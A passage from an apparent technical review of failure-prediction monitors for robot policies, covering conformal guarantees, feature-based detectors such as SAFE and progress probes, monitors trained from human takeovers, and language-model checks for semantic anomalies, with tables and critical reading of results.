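Dividing by p loosens the guarantee on misses for policies that rarely fail. With 10,000 environments, δ = 0.01 and a posterior equal to the prior, the formula adds about 16 percentage points to the miss rate if a quarter of rollouts fail, and 34 points if a tenth fail. With a 2% failure rate, it adds more than 100 points, so the bound no longer limits the miss rate. The researchers acknowledge that such policies may require a very large number of samples.

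They tested the method on a drone flying between obstacles and on an arm picking up one of three mugs. The drone's predictor used the four latest depth images and had to predict a collision ten images ahead, because the drone takes half a second to stop. In the harder drone test, they hid some obstacles behind others. They tested the mug predictor with three policies of different quality.

| Test | Policy fails | Bound on prediction error | Error in simulation | Errors on the real robot |
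| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

In every test, the trained predictors had a lower error rate than a predictor that never raises an alarm, whose error rate equals the policy's failure rate. In the real flights, they caught all 11 failures and stopped 3 of 19 successes. With only 11 failures, this result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 24%. On the real arm, they missed 2 of 23 failures and flagged 8 of 67 successes.

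These results required 20,000 simulated environments for each drone setting and 10,000 for the mugs. The guarantee also holds only for environments from the same distribution, and the tasks were short (a grasp took five steps).

### SAFE: reading a VLA's internal features

A VLA does many tasks, so collecting thousands of rollouts for each would be impractical. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues instead train one predictor on several tasks to recognise failures on others. Its input is the features in the VLA's last layer, just before the network turns them into actions. When Gu and colleagues plotted these features in two dimensions for a VLA called π0-FAST, the failing parts of rollouts from different tasks fell in the same region. In one rollout, the features entered this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot.

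SAFE has two small versions. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network and trains it with the rollout's label at every step. SAFE-MLP gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values so far. Training pushes the total at step t towards t in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. The value at step τ of a T-step rollout is included in T − τ + 1 of these totals, so the first steps have the most weight in the loss, although they usually contain the least evidence of failure.

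On LIBERO-10, the researchers trained on seven tasks and held out three, using three random splits. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or account for how early an alarm comes. Averaged over four combinations of policy and benchmark, SAFE-MLP scored 0.81 on tasks in its training set and 0.78 on held-out tasks, and SAFE-LSTM scored 0.82 and 0.77.

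A simple nearest-neighbour score matched SAFE on the training tasks, at 0.81, but fell to 0.74 on the held-out ones. LogpZO fell from 0.80 to 0.71. On held-out tasks, SAFE had a clear advantage for OpenVLA, but for π0-FAST, STAC did slightly better than either version of SAFE.

### Hide-and-Seek: finding the failure within the rollout

Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that the main weakness of this approach is copying a rollout's label to every step. In failed LIBERO-10 rollouts, the failure began on average 40% of the way through for OpenVLA and 48% for π0, so the copied label marks many normal steps as failures.

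Their method also needs only rollout labels, but it compares one failed rollout with one successful rollout at a time. The first training loss is

max(0, m − maxₜ sₜ(failed) + maxₜ sₜ(successful))

where m is a margin. This requires the highest score in the failed rollout to exceed the highest score in the successful one, but the high score can come at any step. The second loss takes the step where the score rises most as the likely start of the failure, and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. Since this guess is unreliable at first, training uses only the first loss for 50 passes through the data.

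To test whether labelling was the problem, Park and colleagues trained their detector with copied labels, keeping all other settings the same. Balanced accuracy was 19 percentage points lower than with the original labels on both OpenVLA and π0. Replacing the method's own guesses of failure times with times marked by GPT-5.2, a multimodal model, made almost no difference on OpenVLA and had mixed effects on π0. If this holds more widely, it may not be worth paying people to mark when each failure began in the training data.

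Park and colleagues also compared their method with SAFE and several novelty scores on the same rollouts. Each cell gives balanced accuracy on tasks in the training set, then on held-out tasks.

| Policy and test | logpZO | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 65.8%, 54.5% | 82.3%, 77.5% | 85.2%, 83.4% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 78.6%, 68.1% | 87.0%, 80.1% | 88.5%, 89.2% |
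| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 61.8%, 67.4% | 78.8%, 64.1% | 85.6%, 71.3% |
| π0.5, real cubes | 69.9%, 66.0% | 99.2%, 79.7% | 96.6%, 91.4% |
| π0.5, real kitchen objects | 89.5%, 83.7% | 78.4%, 87.8% | 96.8%, 97.2% |

The logpZO in this table is a modified version of the original novelty score. Park and colleagues, following SAFE, fitted one model to successes and another to failures, then subtracted one score from the other. All three methods therefore had failure data, and the table shows how much the results depend on the way a method uses it.

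Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the marked start of the failure, by 2% to 8% of the rollout on average. SAFE-MLP's alarms came after it in three of four settings, by as much as 27%, probably because its running total takes time to build up. Four raters agreed with GPT-5.2's failure times in 91% of their judgements, though they saw its answer before judging.

However, a small average lead is weak evidence that the monitor predicted anything. The researchers set the threshold to allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful rollouts, and similar stray alarms must also occur in rollouts that later fail. If a fifth of the failed OpenVLA rollouts had a stray alarm halfway to the start of the failure, and the other alarms came exactly when the failure started, the average lead would be 4%, which is what Park and colleagues measured on the training tasks.

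### Progress probes: no failures needed

Bhardwaj and colleagues also read a VLA's internal features, but they train only on successful demonstrations. Each step of a demonstration has an automatic label, the fraction of time remaining, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A progress probe is a linear function, fitted by ordinary regression, that estimates this fraction from the features of one layer. If a successful attempt takes μ steps on average, the monitor's score at step t is

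estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

A robot that should be half finished but still appears to be at the start has a score of 0.5.

Their simulated test is the most useful comparison with failure-trained monitors because it scored every method on the same 600 rollouts of π0.5, half of them failures. The probe was trained on 300 successful demonstrations, and SAFE was trained on the same 300 plus 300 failures. LogpZO here is the ordinary version, which uses no failure data. The held-out figures are averages over every possible split of the six tasks into three for training and three for testing.

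| Monitor | Failures in training | AUROC, all tasks in training | AUROC, held-out tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| logpZO | 0 | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Progress probe | 0 | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 300 | 0.923 | 0.859 |
| SAFE-MLP | 300 | 0.930 | 0.896 |

When all the tasks were in the training set, training on 300 failures improved AUROC by only about 0.02. On new tasks, SAFE did far better than logpZO, presumably because a new task raises logpZO's novelty score even when the robot succeeds. But the probe did as well as SAFE without training on any failures.

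Part of the probe's success probably comes from its use of elapsed time. Its score includes t/μ, so a probe that always gave the same estimate would still give a high score to any rollout that ran much longer than usual, as most failures do. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how well the monitors separated individual steps before a failure from those after it, SAFE-MLP scored 0.87 on held-out tasks and the probe scored 0.79. Failure data may therefore be more useful for finding when a rollout goes wrong than for classifying finished rollouts.

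At a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts, SAFE-LSTM had detected 37% of failures by the halfway point of the rollout, compared with 19% for the probe and 8% for SAFE-MLP. By the end, SAFE-MLP had detected the most, with 77%.

The results on a real arm are harder to interpret. For monitors trained on all six tasks, the reported averages are 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for logpZO, but the scores listed for each task average 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for logpZO. The probe scored 0.26 on a coffee-bean pouring task, well below chance, but 0.84 when that task was held out of training. Each task had only ten failures. With three tasks held out, the probe averaged 0.81, logpZO 0.69 and SAFE-MLP 0.60.

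### Forecasting the result of the next action

Two policies could propose different actions in the same scene, only one of which would knock over a cup. A monitor that uses only the camera images gives both policies the same score until the robot moves. Predictors based on a world model instead estimate the scene after the proposed action and score that estimate.

Liu and colleagues train their monitor, ReAP, in two stages. In the first, a detector learns to compress the current images into a short vector and convert that vector into a risk score, using the ramp labels shown earlier. In the second, the detector is frozen and another network learns to predict what the vector will be after the robot executes the proposed actions. The frozen detector then scores the predicted vector. Because the second network doesn't have to generate images, it can model mainly the information relevant to failure.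 ReAP raises an alarm if either the current score or the predicted score crosses its own threshold.

*Foresight* (2026) starts with a general world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, which also predicts features of future video instead of pixels and takes the robot's actions into account. The model's visual encoder stays frozen while its predictor trains on rollouts from the target robot. At each replanning step, the model receives eight frames and the proposed action chunk, and a small detector turns its 1,408 features into a failure probability. Foresight therefore learns to forecast before it learns which features signal failure, the reverse of ReAP's order.

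Liu and colleagues tested ReAP's two parts separately, which allows a direct comparison between forecasting and assessing the current state. Each cell gives balanced accuracy, then average detection time, on LIBERO-10. Missed failures are assigned a detection time of 1.

| Monitor | OpenVLA | π0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random network distillation | 71.5%, 0.60 | 87.4%, 0.41 |
| SAFE-MLP | 68.7%, 0.64 | 86.9%, 0.38 |
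| ReAP, present only | 74.4%, 0.45 | 83.8%, 0.47 |
| ReAP, forecast only | 76.4%, 0.41 | 83.1%, 0.46 |
| ReAP, either | 77.0%, 0.33 | 86.5%, 0.40 |

Forecasting alone brought the average alarm forward by 4% of the rollout on OpenVLA and by less than 1% on π0. The gain should be small, because even a perfect forecast of the next chunk can reveal a failure only one chunk earlier. On Square, a chunk is eight executed steps, or 2% of the 400-step limit. Accepting an alarm from either part brought a larger gain, but on π0 ReAP was still no faster or more accurate than SAFE-MLP. FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy on OpenVLA (80.8%), but its detection time was 0.81.

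The average also understates the value of a well-timed forecast. A warning just before the gripper releases a glass lets the policy sample a different action, but one chunk later the glass has already fallen. Park and colleagues tried a simple version of this without a world model. They sampled several chunks from π0, scored each with Hide-and-Seek and executed the one with the lowest score. Success rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

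Forecasting also requires failure data, because a world model trained only on successful grasps may predict a nut in the gripper after every attempt, even a failed one. It also can't predict a slip caused by friction that can't be inferred from the images or actions.

Liu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 69% for SAFE-MLP with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, while Park and colleagues measured 82% or 78%. The policies had similar success rates, so the gap probably comes from differences in data, training and thresholds. It is larger than most differences between methods, which is a good reason to trust only comparisons on the same rollouts.

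### What failures cost to collect

Failures take longer to collect as the policy improves. A policy that fails 10% of the time needs about 3,000 attempts to produce 300 failures naturally. At a minute each, that is 50 hours of robot time, with someone resetting the scene and replacing anything that breaks. At a 2% failure rate, it is 250 hours.

Smaller sets of recorded failures can be enough to train a predictor. Park and colleagues trained on 210 rollouts for each simulated benchmark, and at π0's 84.2% success rate, about 33 of those would have been failures. They trained their real-robot predictors on 72 rollouts from three tasks, probably including fewer than 30 failures. They didn't cause any of these failures by disturbing the robot, so all of them were the policy's own.

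Simulation can provide failures without breaking anything. Farid, Snyder and colleagues trained predictors only in simulation, and these worked on real robots. That depended on matching the simulator well to the real robots, for example by replaying recorded flights of the real drone in the simulator. Matching friction and contact for a slipping nut would be harder.

A designer who has no recorded failures can start with a progress probe or a novelty score and save the failures that occur during use. This data will underrepresent the kinds of failure that the first monitor interrupts, because nobody sees how an interrupted rollout would have ended. Farid, Snyder and colleagues addressed this by repeating interrupted flights without the predictor and by letting the robot arm continue after an alarm. This is reasonable only when failures have minor consequences.

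### New tasks, new failures and new policies

In Park and colleagues' five comparisons, balanced accuracy fell on held-out tasks by an average of 4 percentage points for Hide-and-Seek and 7 for SAFE-MLP. The drops varied widely between comparisons. Hide-and-Seek lost 14 points on VLABench and none on the kitchen objects. A held-out task can be easier than the training tasks, so a small drop doesn't prove that the predictor has learned something general.

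The threshold is also less reliable on a new task. Park and colleagues set it using successes on the training tasks, and they acknowledge that the conformal guarantee then holds only approximately. A progress probe's score also depends on how long a normal attempt takes, which the designer may not know for a new task.

None of these splits held out a type of failure. A new task with different objects can still fail through the same drops, stalls and missed grasps as the old ones, and the "failure zone" in SAFE may cover only those common failures. A designer could test this by removing every drop from the training set and measuring how many drops the predictor catches. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that a predictor trained on failures can miss a kind it has never seen. A novelty score might still catch such a failure if it leads to unfamiliar observations.

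A change of policy is harder to handle than a change of task. SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and progress probes use the features of one particular network as input, so a predictor trained on OpenVLA can't be used directly on π0. Even retraining the same network can change what its features mean. ReAP's detector uses only camera images, so a designer could reuse it with a new policy, but it was trained on the old policy's mistakes. If the old policy usually dropped objects and the new one usually picks up the wrong object, the images that used to signal failure will rarely appear.

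## Learning when to ask from human interventions

Designers rarely want a robot to fail hundreds of times on a real job just to train its monitor. Usually a person watches a new robot and takes over when an attempt seems to be going wrong. These interventions can also train the monitor, because each one marks a moment when the person thought the robot was heading for failure. A monitor that learns to recognise such moments can call for help, so the person no longer has to watch all the time.

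### Turning a takeover into labels

In the Square timeline described earlier, the fingers close off-centre on the nut at step 64 and the nut slips at step 90. Suppose instead that a person notices the tilt, takes control at step 84, fixes the grip and hands back control at step 120. If the designer treats the 20 steps before any takeover as risky, steps 64 to 83 are labelled "failure", steps 84 to 119 are labelled "human", and the rest are labelled "normal". The monitor then has 20 examples of a bad grip, even though the nut never fell.

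The policy can learn from the same takeover. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) counts an action chunk as fully corrected only if the person supplied every action in it. This 36-step takeover contains 21 overlapping 16-step chunks that meet this condition.

The monitor's labels depend heavily on when the person reacts.

| Takeover | Steps labelled "failure" | What happens in those steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
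| Step 60 | 40–59 | A normal approach to the nut |
| Step 84 | 64–83 | The gripper holds the nut off-centre |
| Step 100 | 80–99 | The lift continues, then the nut falls |

The monitor learns to raise false alarms on ordinary approaches if a cautious person steps in at step 60. If a slow person steps in at step 100, the bad grasp is labelled as normal, and the monitor learns mainly to detect a nut that has already fallen.

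### Asking when the policy would disagree with an expert

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) describes SafeDAgger, an early method of this kind that didn't use human takeovers and was tested on a simulated racing car. It extends DAgger, the training method described earlier, with a small network that predicts whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 2.5% of the steering range. When the network predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only those states go into the next round of training.

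The expert was a rule-based controller that could read the simulator's full state. With the expert available, the car drove perfectly after its initial training, and the expert was in control 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic. Both shares fell over the next three rounds, after which the policy also drove perfectly without the expert. Zhang and Cho saw a similar trend when the network predicted disagreement one second ahead, which would give a human driver some warning.

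However, disagreement with an expert is a poor measure of risk. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) points out that a gripper can safely move quite differently from the expert while crossing open space, but a small difference during a grasp can make the grasp fail.

### Two triggers and a budget

ThriftyDAgger calls a person if either of two scores is too high. For novelty, it trains five policies on different random samples of the demonstrations and measures how much their proposed actions vary. For risk, it uses

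risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q estimates the probability that the policy will reach its goal after taking action a in state s, with a slight discount for goals further away. One of Hoque and colleagues' examples of a risky state is a ring wedged against the side of the cylinder it should go over.

The user sets a budget, which was 1% of time steps in the experiments. With that budget, each threshold is the 99th percentile of its score over states the robot has already visited. Each trigger gets its own 1%, so the total can approach twice the budget. The reported rates were 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk. The person keeps control until the policy's proposed action is close to theirs and the risk is below its median, which makes takeovers longer but less frequent.

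Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to look after three simulated robots and play a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average. When participants watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1, even though the participants had no card game to play.

### Learning a value from finished attempts

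Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, trained a risk estimate on whole rollouts that people had labelled as successes or failures. Their robot had to open latched doors and drive into real meeting rooms. Each step's training target was

G = γᵈ r

where r is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, d is the distance from that step to the end of the rollout, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Early steps therefore have targets near zero, much like the ramp labels in the previous section. Measuring d by how much the camera image changed worked slightly better than measuring it in time, possibly because a stationary robot produces many near-identical images with different time-based targets.

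The training and test data came from about 9,000 rollouts by more than 100 versions of the policy. The robot asked for help when the estimated value stayed below −0.15 for two seconds. On held-out rollouts, this rule caught 81% of failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct. A classifier trained to give every step its rollout's label caught 74% of failures, and 73% of its alarms were correct.

The paper reports that the robot asked for help unnecessarily in 14% of successful attempts, but this figure seems to be the share of alarms that were false. The reported accuracy of 89% implies that about a third of the test rollouts failed and that the monitor interrupted about 7% of the successes. If the monitor caught the same share of failures and interrupted the same share of successes for a policy that fails 15% of the time, 68% of its alarms would be correct. For a policy that fails 5% of the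 time, only 38% would be. The share of correct alarms can therefore fall because the policy has improved, even if the monitor is no worse at detecting failures.

### Predicting the next takeover

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) trained its monitor on human takeovers, so it needed no completed failures. An encoder compresses the images and robot state into a short vector, and a dynamics model predicts the next vector from the current one and an action. The policy uses the same vectors, so the monitor can simulate ten steps ahead. At each step, the policy chooses an action and the dynamics model predicts its result. Because the dynamics model is partly random, the monitor averages its scores over 200 simulated futures.

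The failure classifier sorts states into three classes: just before a human takeover, under human control, and normal. The separate class for human control helps because the scene often looks almost the same just before and just after a takeover. If the states under human control were labeled normal, nearly identical scenes would have opposite labels.

Before using the classifier, the monitor checks for novelty by measuring how far the predicted states are from the nearest states in the human demonstrations, and it calls a person if they are too far away. Otherwise, it calls a person when the classifier has flagged five of the last ten states. Liu, Dass and colleagues keep the two checks separate because the novelty check detects unfamiliar scenes that may lead to trouble later, while the classifier can detect small errors at critical moments that the novelty check may miss.

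They tested the system over three rounds of deployment and retrained it after each. A person watched the whole first round to supply the initial labels. The table gives the success rate of the robot and person together in the second and third rounds. Both methods had a similar number of interventions.

| Task | Takeover-trained monitor | ThriftyDAgger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5%, then 100% | 90.0%, then 88.1% |
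| Threading (simulated) | 93.2%, then 98.7% | 75.6%, then 77.5% |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 83.5%, then 92.5% | 50.9%, then 57.5% |
| Assembling gears (real) | 80.0%, then 82.9% | 62.0%, then 70.0% |

Better alarms may explain only part of this large gap. Each method also trained its own policy, and a first round under full supervision probably gave the takeover-trained system better corrections to learn from.

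A separate test compared the monitor's alarms with takeovers by a person who watched every rollout. The number of steps that both flagged, divided by the number that either flagged, was between 0.21 and 0.32, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for the other monitors. If the monitor and the person flag equally many steps, a score of 0.28 means only 44% of the steps flagged by the monitor were also flagged by the person. In the Square task (nut assembly), alarms and takeovers were 89 steps apart on average. The team still completed every attempt in the third round, probably because mistakes in these slow tasks are easy to correct. Alarms this poorly timed might be useless on a faster task.

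### From one task to many

Liu, Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to many tasks with Sirius-Fleet. They train one world model on a wide range of tasks, freeze it, and add a small failure classifier for each task. The world model uses recent camera images to predict 20 possible futures, each 20 steps long. Its predictions were more accurate than those of models trained on single tasks, with less than half the error on three of the five tasks compared.

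Unlike the 2023 dynamics model, this one doesn't take the policy's actions as input. It predicts how similar scenes usually continued in the demonstrations it was trained on, so it could predict a good grasp when the policy is about to miss.

Sirius-Fleet adjusts both of its alarms after each round. It fine-tunes the failure classifiers on the newest takeovers only. For novelty it uses PCA-kmeans distances, with clusters from all rounds so far, and sets the threshold at a percentile θ that depends on p, the share of human intervention on that task:

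θ = 95.2 − 17.7 e^(−3.2p)

The stated aim is to raise the threshold on tasks that need less help, but the printed formula lowers it, giving the 77.5th percentile with no intervention and the 94.5th with constant intervention. The accompanying chart has 1 − p on its horizontal axis, and replacing p with 1 − p in the formula gives the intended behaviour. Anyone reproducing the system should check the formula.

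Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds on 12 simulated and 10 real tasks. The policy's success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real robot, and with help it was above 95% in both. They measured the return on human effort as

success rate / (1 + H/T)

where H is the amount of human intervention and T is the total number of steps. This number rose over the rounds, and they report that the monitor asked for less help. However, the ratio also rises when only the policy improves. If a person controls 10% of the steps throughout and success goes from 80% to 96%, it increases from 0.73 to 0.87 with no reduction in work. It also doesn't count the times when a person responds to an alarm, looks at the robot and decides to leave it alone.

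### What the novelty trigger adds

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with each trigger removed, on a simulated task in which an arm puts a ring over a cylinder. The count of human steps excludes the initial demonstrations.

| Triggers | Human steps in training | Success alone | Requests in 20 attempts | Success with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 4,153 | 73% | 27 | 20 of 20 |
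| Risk only | 2,555 | 49% | 12 | 12 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 936 | 49% | 30 | 18 of 20 |

The policy trained with both triggers did best without human help, but it was also trained on far more human corrections. The results with help are a fairer comparison of the single triggers, because those two policies did equally well without it. Help raised success from 49% to 90% with the novelty trigger and to 60% with the risk trigger, though requests for help were 2.5 times as frequent with the novelty trigger. With 20 attempts each, some of this difference could be chance.

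A block-stacking test gives stronger evidence for the novelty trigger. Policies trained with both triggers succeeded without help in 52% of attempts, compared with 31% for novelty only and 8% for risk only. The risk-only policy received 1,922 steps of human correction, more than twice the novelty-only policy's 841, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why it did worse.

These results don't show that unfamiliar observations are a good reason to ask for help, because ThriftyDAgger's novelty score measures disagreement between proposed actions. The risk trigger was also weak. Liu, Dass and colleagues found that its estimate of success tended to rise as the task progressed, which caused false alarms early in a rollout and missed failures near the end. They also found that policy ensembles often disagree when the gripper is about to grasp or release something, even when nothing is wrong. With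 a better risk estimate, the novelty trigger might add less.

Sirius-Fleet provides a more direct test because its novelty score is based on observations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each detector's alarms overlapped with human takeovers on five simulated tasks. The overlap averaged 47% for novelty alone, 59% for the failure classifier alone and 74% for both together. For novelty alone, it ranged from 11% for turning off a tap to 85% for placing a coffee mug.

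For each task, the combined figure is within about three points of what two independent detectors would produce, so the novelty trigger seems to catch cases that the classifier misses. But the figures are also consistent with a measure that ignores false alarms, which even random extra alarms would raise. Judging whether the novelty trigger is worth keeping would require knowing how often it fired when the person saw no reason to step in.

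### People who step in early or late

Gokmen and colleagues report that people told to stop the robot before it failed tended to stop it too early or too late. Some stopped attempts that were going well because the robot's body made its movements look strange. In other cases, the robot went from safe to dangerous too quickly for anyone to react.

People may also take longer to intervene as a deployment goes on. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) argues that people come to trust a policy as it improves, and wait to see whether it recovers. In the paper's driving simulations, people sometimes waited like this, sometimes failed to react in time, and occasionally took control too late to prevent a crash.

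Their remedy assumes that a person takes over when the total cost of the policy's recent errors exceeds the person's tolerance at that moment. After each takeover, or once all the data has been collected, people report roughly how tolerant they were. If a person took over at a tolerance of 5, the preceding steps had a total cost above 5. If a person let the policy continue at a tolerance of 3, those steps had a total cost of at most 3. The method trains a cost function to assign a higher total cost to the first group of steps than to the second. It doesn't compare the first group with steps where a person let the policy continue at a tolerance of 8, because those steps could have had the higher total cost.

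This avoids treating every step before a takeover as equally bad. Zhu and colleagues tested it in three driving environments and with a simulated humanoid, and report fewer crashes than with methods that ignored the delays. They used the cost function to retrain the policy, so it still needs testing as an alarm.

Each operator's habits also affect the labels. Liu, Dass and colleagues had one person supervise each task, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues had five operators in total. In one Sirius-Fleet example, the operator stepped in first because the robot was not aiming at the object, then because it paused at the grasp, and then because its arm was too stiff to bend down. Another operator might have waited for the pause to end.

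### Attempts that never finish on their own

After a person takes over, nobody learns what the policy would have done. Suppose a person takes over in 30 of 100 attempts, and the policy would have failed in 20 of those 30. A monitor that copied this person exactly would match every label, although a third of its alarms would be unnecessary. These unnecessary alarms can't be detected from the monitor's agreement with the person or from the success rate of robot and person together.

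A designer can estimate what share of takeovers were unnecessary by letting the policy continue. In simulation, the designer can restore the state at the moment of takeover and run the policy from there several times, much as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did to find the last recoverable moment. On a real robot, the person could refrain from taking over in a random sample of cases where failure would do no harm.

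A person's decision to leave the robot alone is also informative, but only if they were watching. *MILE* (2025) learns from this decision by modelling how interventions occur. From the second round onwards, however, people in both systems built on takeover labels watch only after an alarm. If the monitor misses a failure, nobody takes over, and the labelling rule would mark the whole failed attempt as normal. In Sirius-Fleet, a missed failure would also lower the intervention share, which would relax the novelty threshold and make further misses more likely. Designers can limit this by checking the outcome of every attempt and having people watch a random sample of those without alarms.

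### Old labels and rare failures

Labels also become outdated when the policy changes. If the old policy dropped off-centre nuts every time but the retrained policy puts them down and grasps them again, the old labels will cause needless calls for help. Gokmen and colleagues assume that each new policy is better than the last, which would make values learned from older rollouts too pessimistic. That is the safer error, but the assumption fails if retraining introduces a new mistake.

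Liu, Dass and colleagues retrain on the data from every round, whereas Sirius-Fleet's classifiers use only the latest takeovers. The newest labels fit the current policy best, but there are fewer of them. If takeovers on a task fall from 40 per 100 attempts to 5, the classifier has only five new takeovers per 100 attempts to learn from, even if each one labels many steps. Liu, Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two choices in their ablations, so it is unclear whether discarding the old labels helped.

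Newer methods try to adapt the request rule. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) presents a method that learns to imitate a person's decision to intervene, and argues that a fixed uncertainty threshold can't adjust as the policy changes. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses the falling rate of human intervention to judge whether a clothes-folding VLA still needs more corrections. That rate could also fall because people trust the robot more or pay less attention, so a designer should check it against the policy's success without help.

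*Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate how far the task has progressed, and the robot asks for help based on changes in that estimate over two timescales. The method uses neither failure labels nor policy-specific uncertainty scores, so its estimates don't depend on labels from an older policy. However, an off-centre nut that is still rising towards the peg may look like good progress until it slips.

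## Asking a language model whether an anomaly matters

A person who responds to a novelty alarm has to look at the scene and decide whether the unfamiliar thing matters. A green towel doesn't matter, but a glass in the arm's path does. Large language models learn from text about everyday objects and hazards, so several groups have tried using them to make this decision.

### Familiar parts in a misleading combination

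*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) starts from two kinds of mistake by Tesla cars. One car detected a stream of traffic lights coming towards it because a truck ahead was carrying switched-off traffic lights. Others braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The object detectors were arguably right, since these were traffic lights and stop signs. Elhafsi and colleagues call such a case a semantic anomaly, meaning that each part of the scene is familiar but the unusual combination misleads the system as a whole.

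In other cases the robot isn't misled, and the danger depends on context. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone whose landing zone is covered in burning debris. The drone can find the zone and land on it, but it shouldn't. A novelty score might well rise here, but it might rise just as much for a harmless pile of autumn leaves.

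### Turning the scene into text

Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor takes a camera image twice a second. An object detector that can search for anything named in words turns the image into a list of objects, such as "a car on the road". The list goes into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model. For each object, the model answers four questions in turn: whether the object is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. A worked example in the prompt describes a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which the car might mistake for a green light.

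They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. For comparison, they tested SCOD, which measures uncertainty in the car's object detections, and a score that measures how far image features are from those in normal driving.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | Normal images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
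| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model, corrected object lists | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |
| Distance from normal images | 48% | 21% |

Most of the language model's errors began with the object detector, which sometimes reported a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. At ordinary traffic lights, the monitor flagged 46% of the images.

The 92% is somewhat inflated, because a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a catch, but false alarms were counted image by image. In the episodes with anomalies, the language model flagged 12% of the normal images. Random alarms at that rate would catch 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. The other monitors were scored the same way, so the gap between them and the language model is better evidence than the 92%.

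The language model caught only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, compared with 80% for SCOD at a similar false-alarm rate. Its answers could also depend on irrelevant details. In two of the cases it got wrong, listing the same objects in a different order reversed its answer.

### Agreeing with people without predicting failure

The second test used CLIPort, a policy trained by imitation to put coloured blocks into bowls. Elhafsi and colleagues added one extra object to the table. In 250 attempts the object was neutral, such as a honey dipper. In another 250 it resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks. The policy mistook the spatula for a block. The researchers gave the language model a correct description of the objects and asked whether the robot might confuse any of them.

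Humans flagged every lookalike and no neutral object. The language model came close, flagging 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the neutral objects. But its alarms barely predicted which attempts would fail.

| Extra object | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookalike | 113 of 136 | 103 of 114 |
| Neutral | 17 of 114 | 22 of 136 |
| Both | 130 of 250 | 125 of 250 |

The language model's balanced accuracy over all 500 attempts is 51%. An autoencoder, which flags images it can't reconstruct well, reaches 54% on the same attempts. A monitor that matched human judgement perfectly would also get 54%, because the policy failed nearly as often with neutral objects as with lookalikes. Agreeing more closely with people could therefore have improved the language model's result very little.

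The prompt partly caused the false alarms, since it included an instruction to flag any similarity "just in case". The larger problem was the policy, which failed in about 30% of attempts with no extra object and often reached for empty parts of the table. Elhafsi and colleagues acknowledge that these unexplained failures limit what such a monitor can predict.

### AESOP: a fast check before a slow question

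A language model that reasons step by step is too slow to query constantly on a moving drone. Sinha and colleagues' system, AESOP, therefore runs a fast novelty check continuously and queries the language model only when that check raises an alarm.

Before deployment, the designers collect observations from normal operation. They turn each one into a short text that describes the robot, its task and the objects in view. An embedding model then converts the text into a vector eᵢ, and the system stores all these vectors. During operation, it converts the current observation into a vector e in the same way and computes

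s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. An exact repeat of a stored observation therefore scores −1, and less familiar scenes score higher. In most of the experiments, Sinha and colleagues used the five closest matches instead of only the closest.

The threshold is a high percentile, usually the 95th, of the scores that stored observations get when each is compared with all the others. This limits false alarms per observation, not per flight, so at 20 checks a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean one needless query per second on average, probably in bursts.

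When the score exceeds the threshold, the language model receives the scene description and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a nearby field. It outputs either a decision that the robot should continue or one of the fallbacks.

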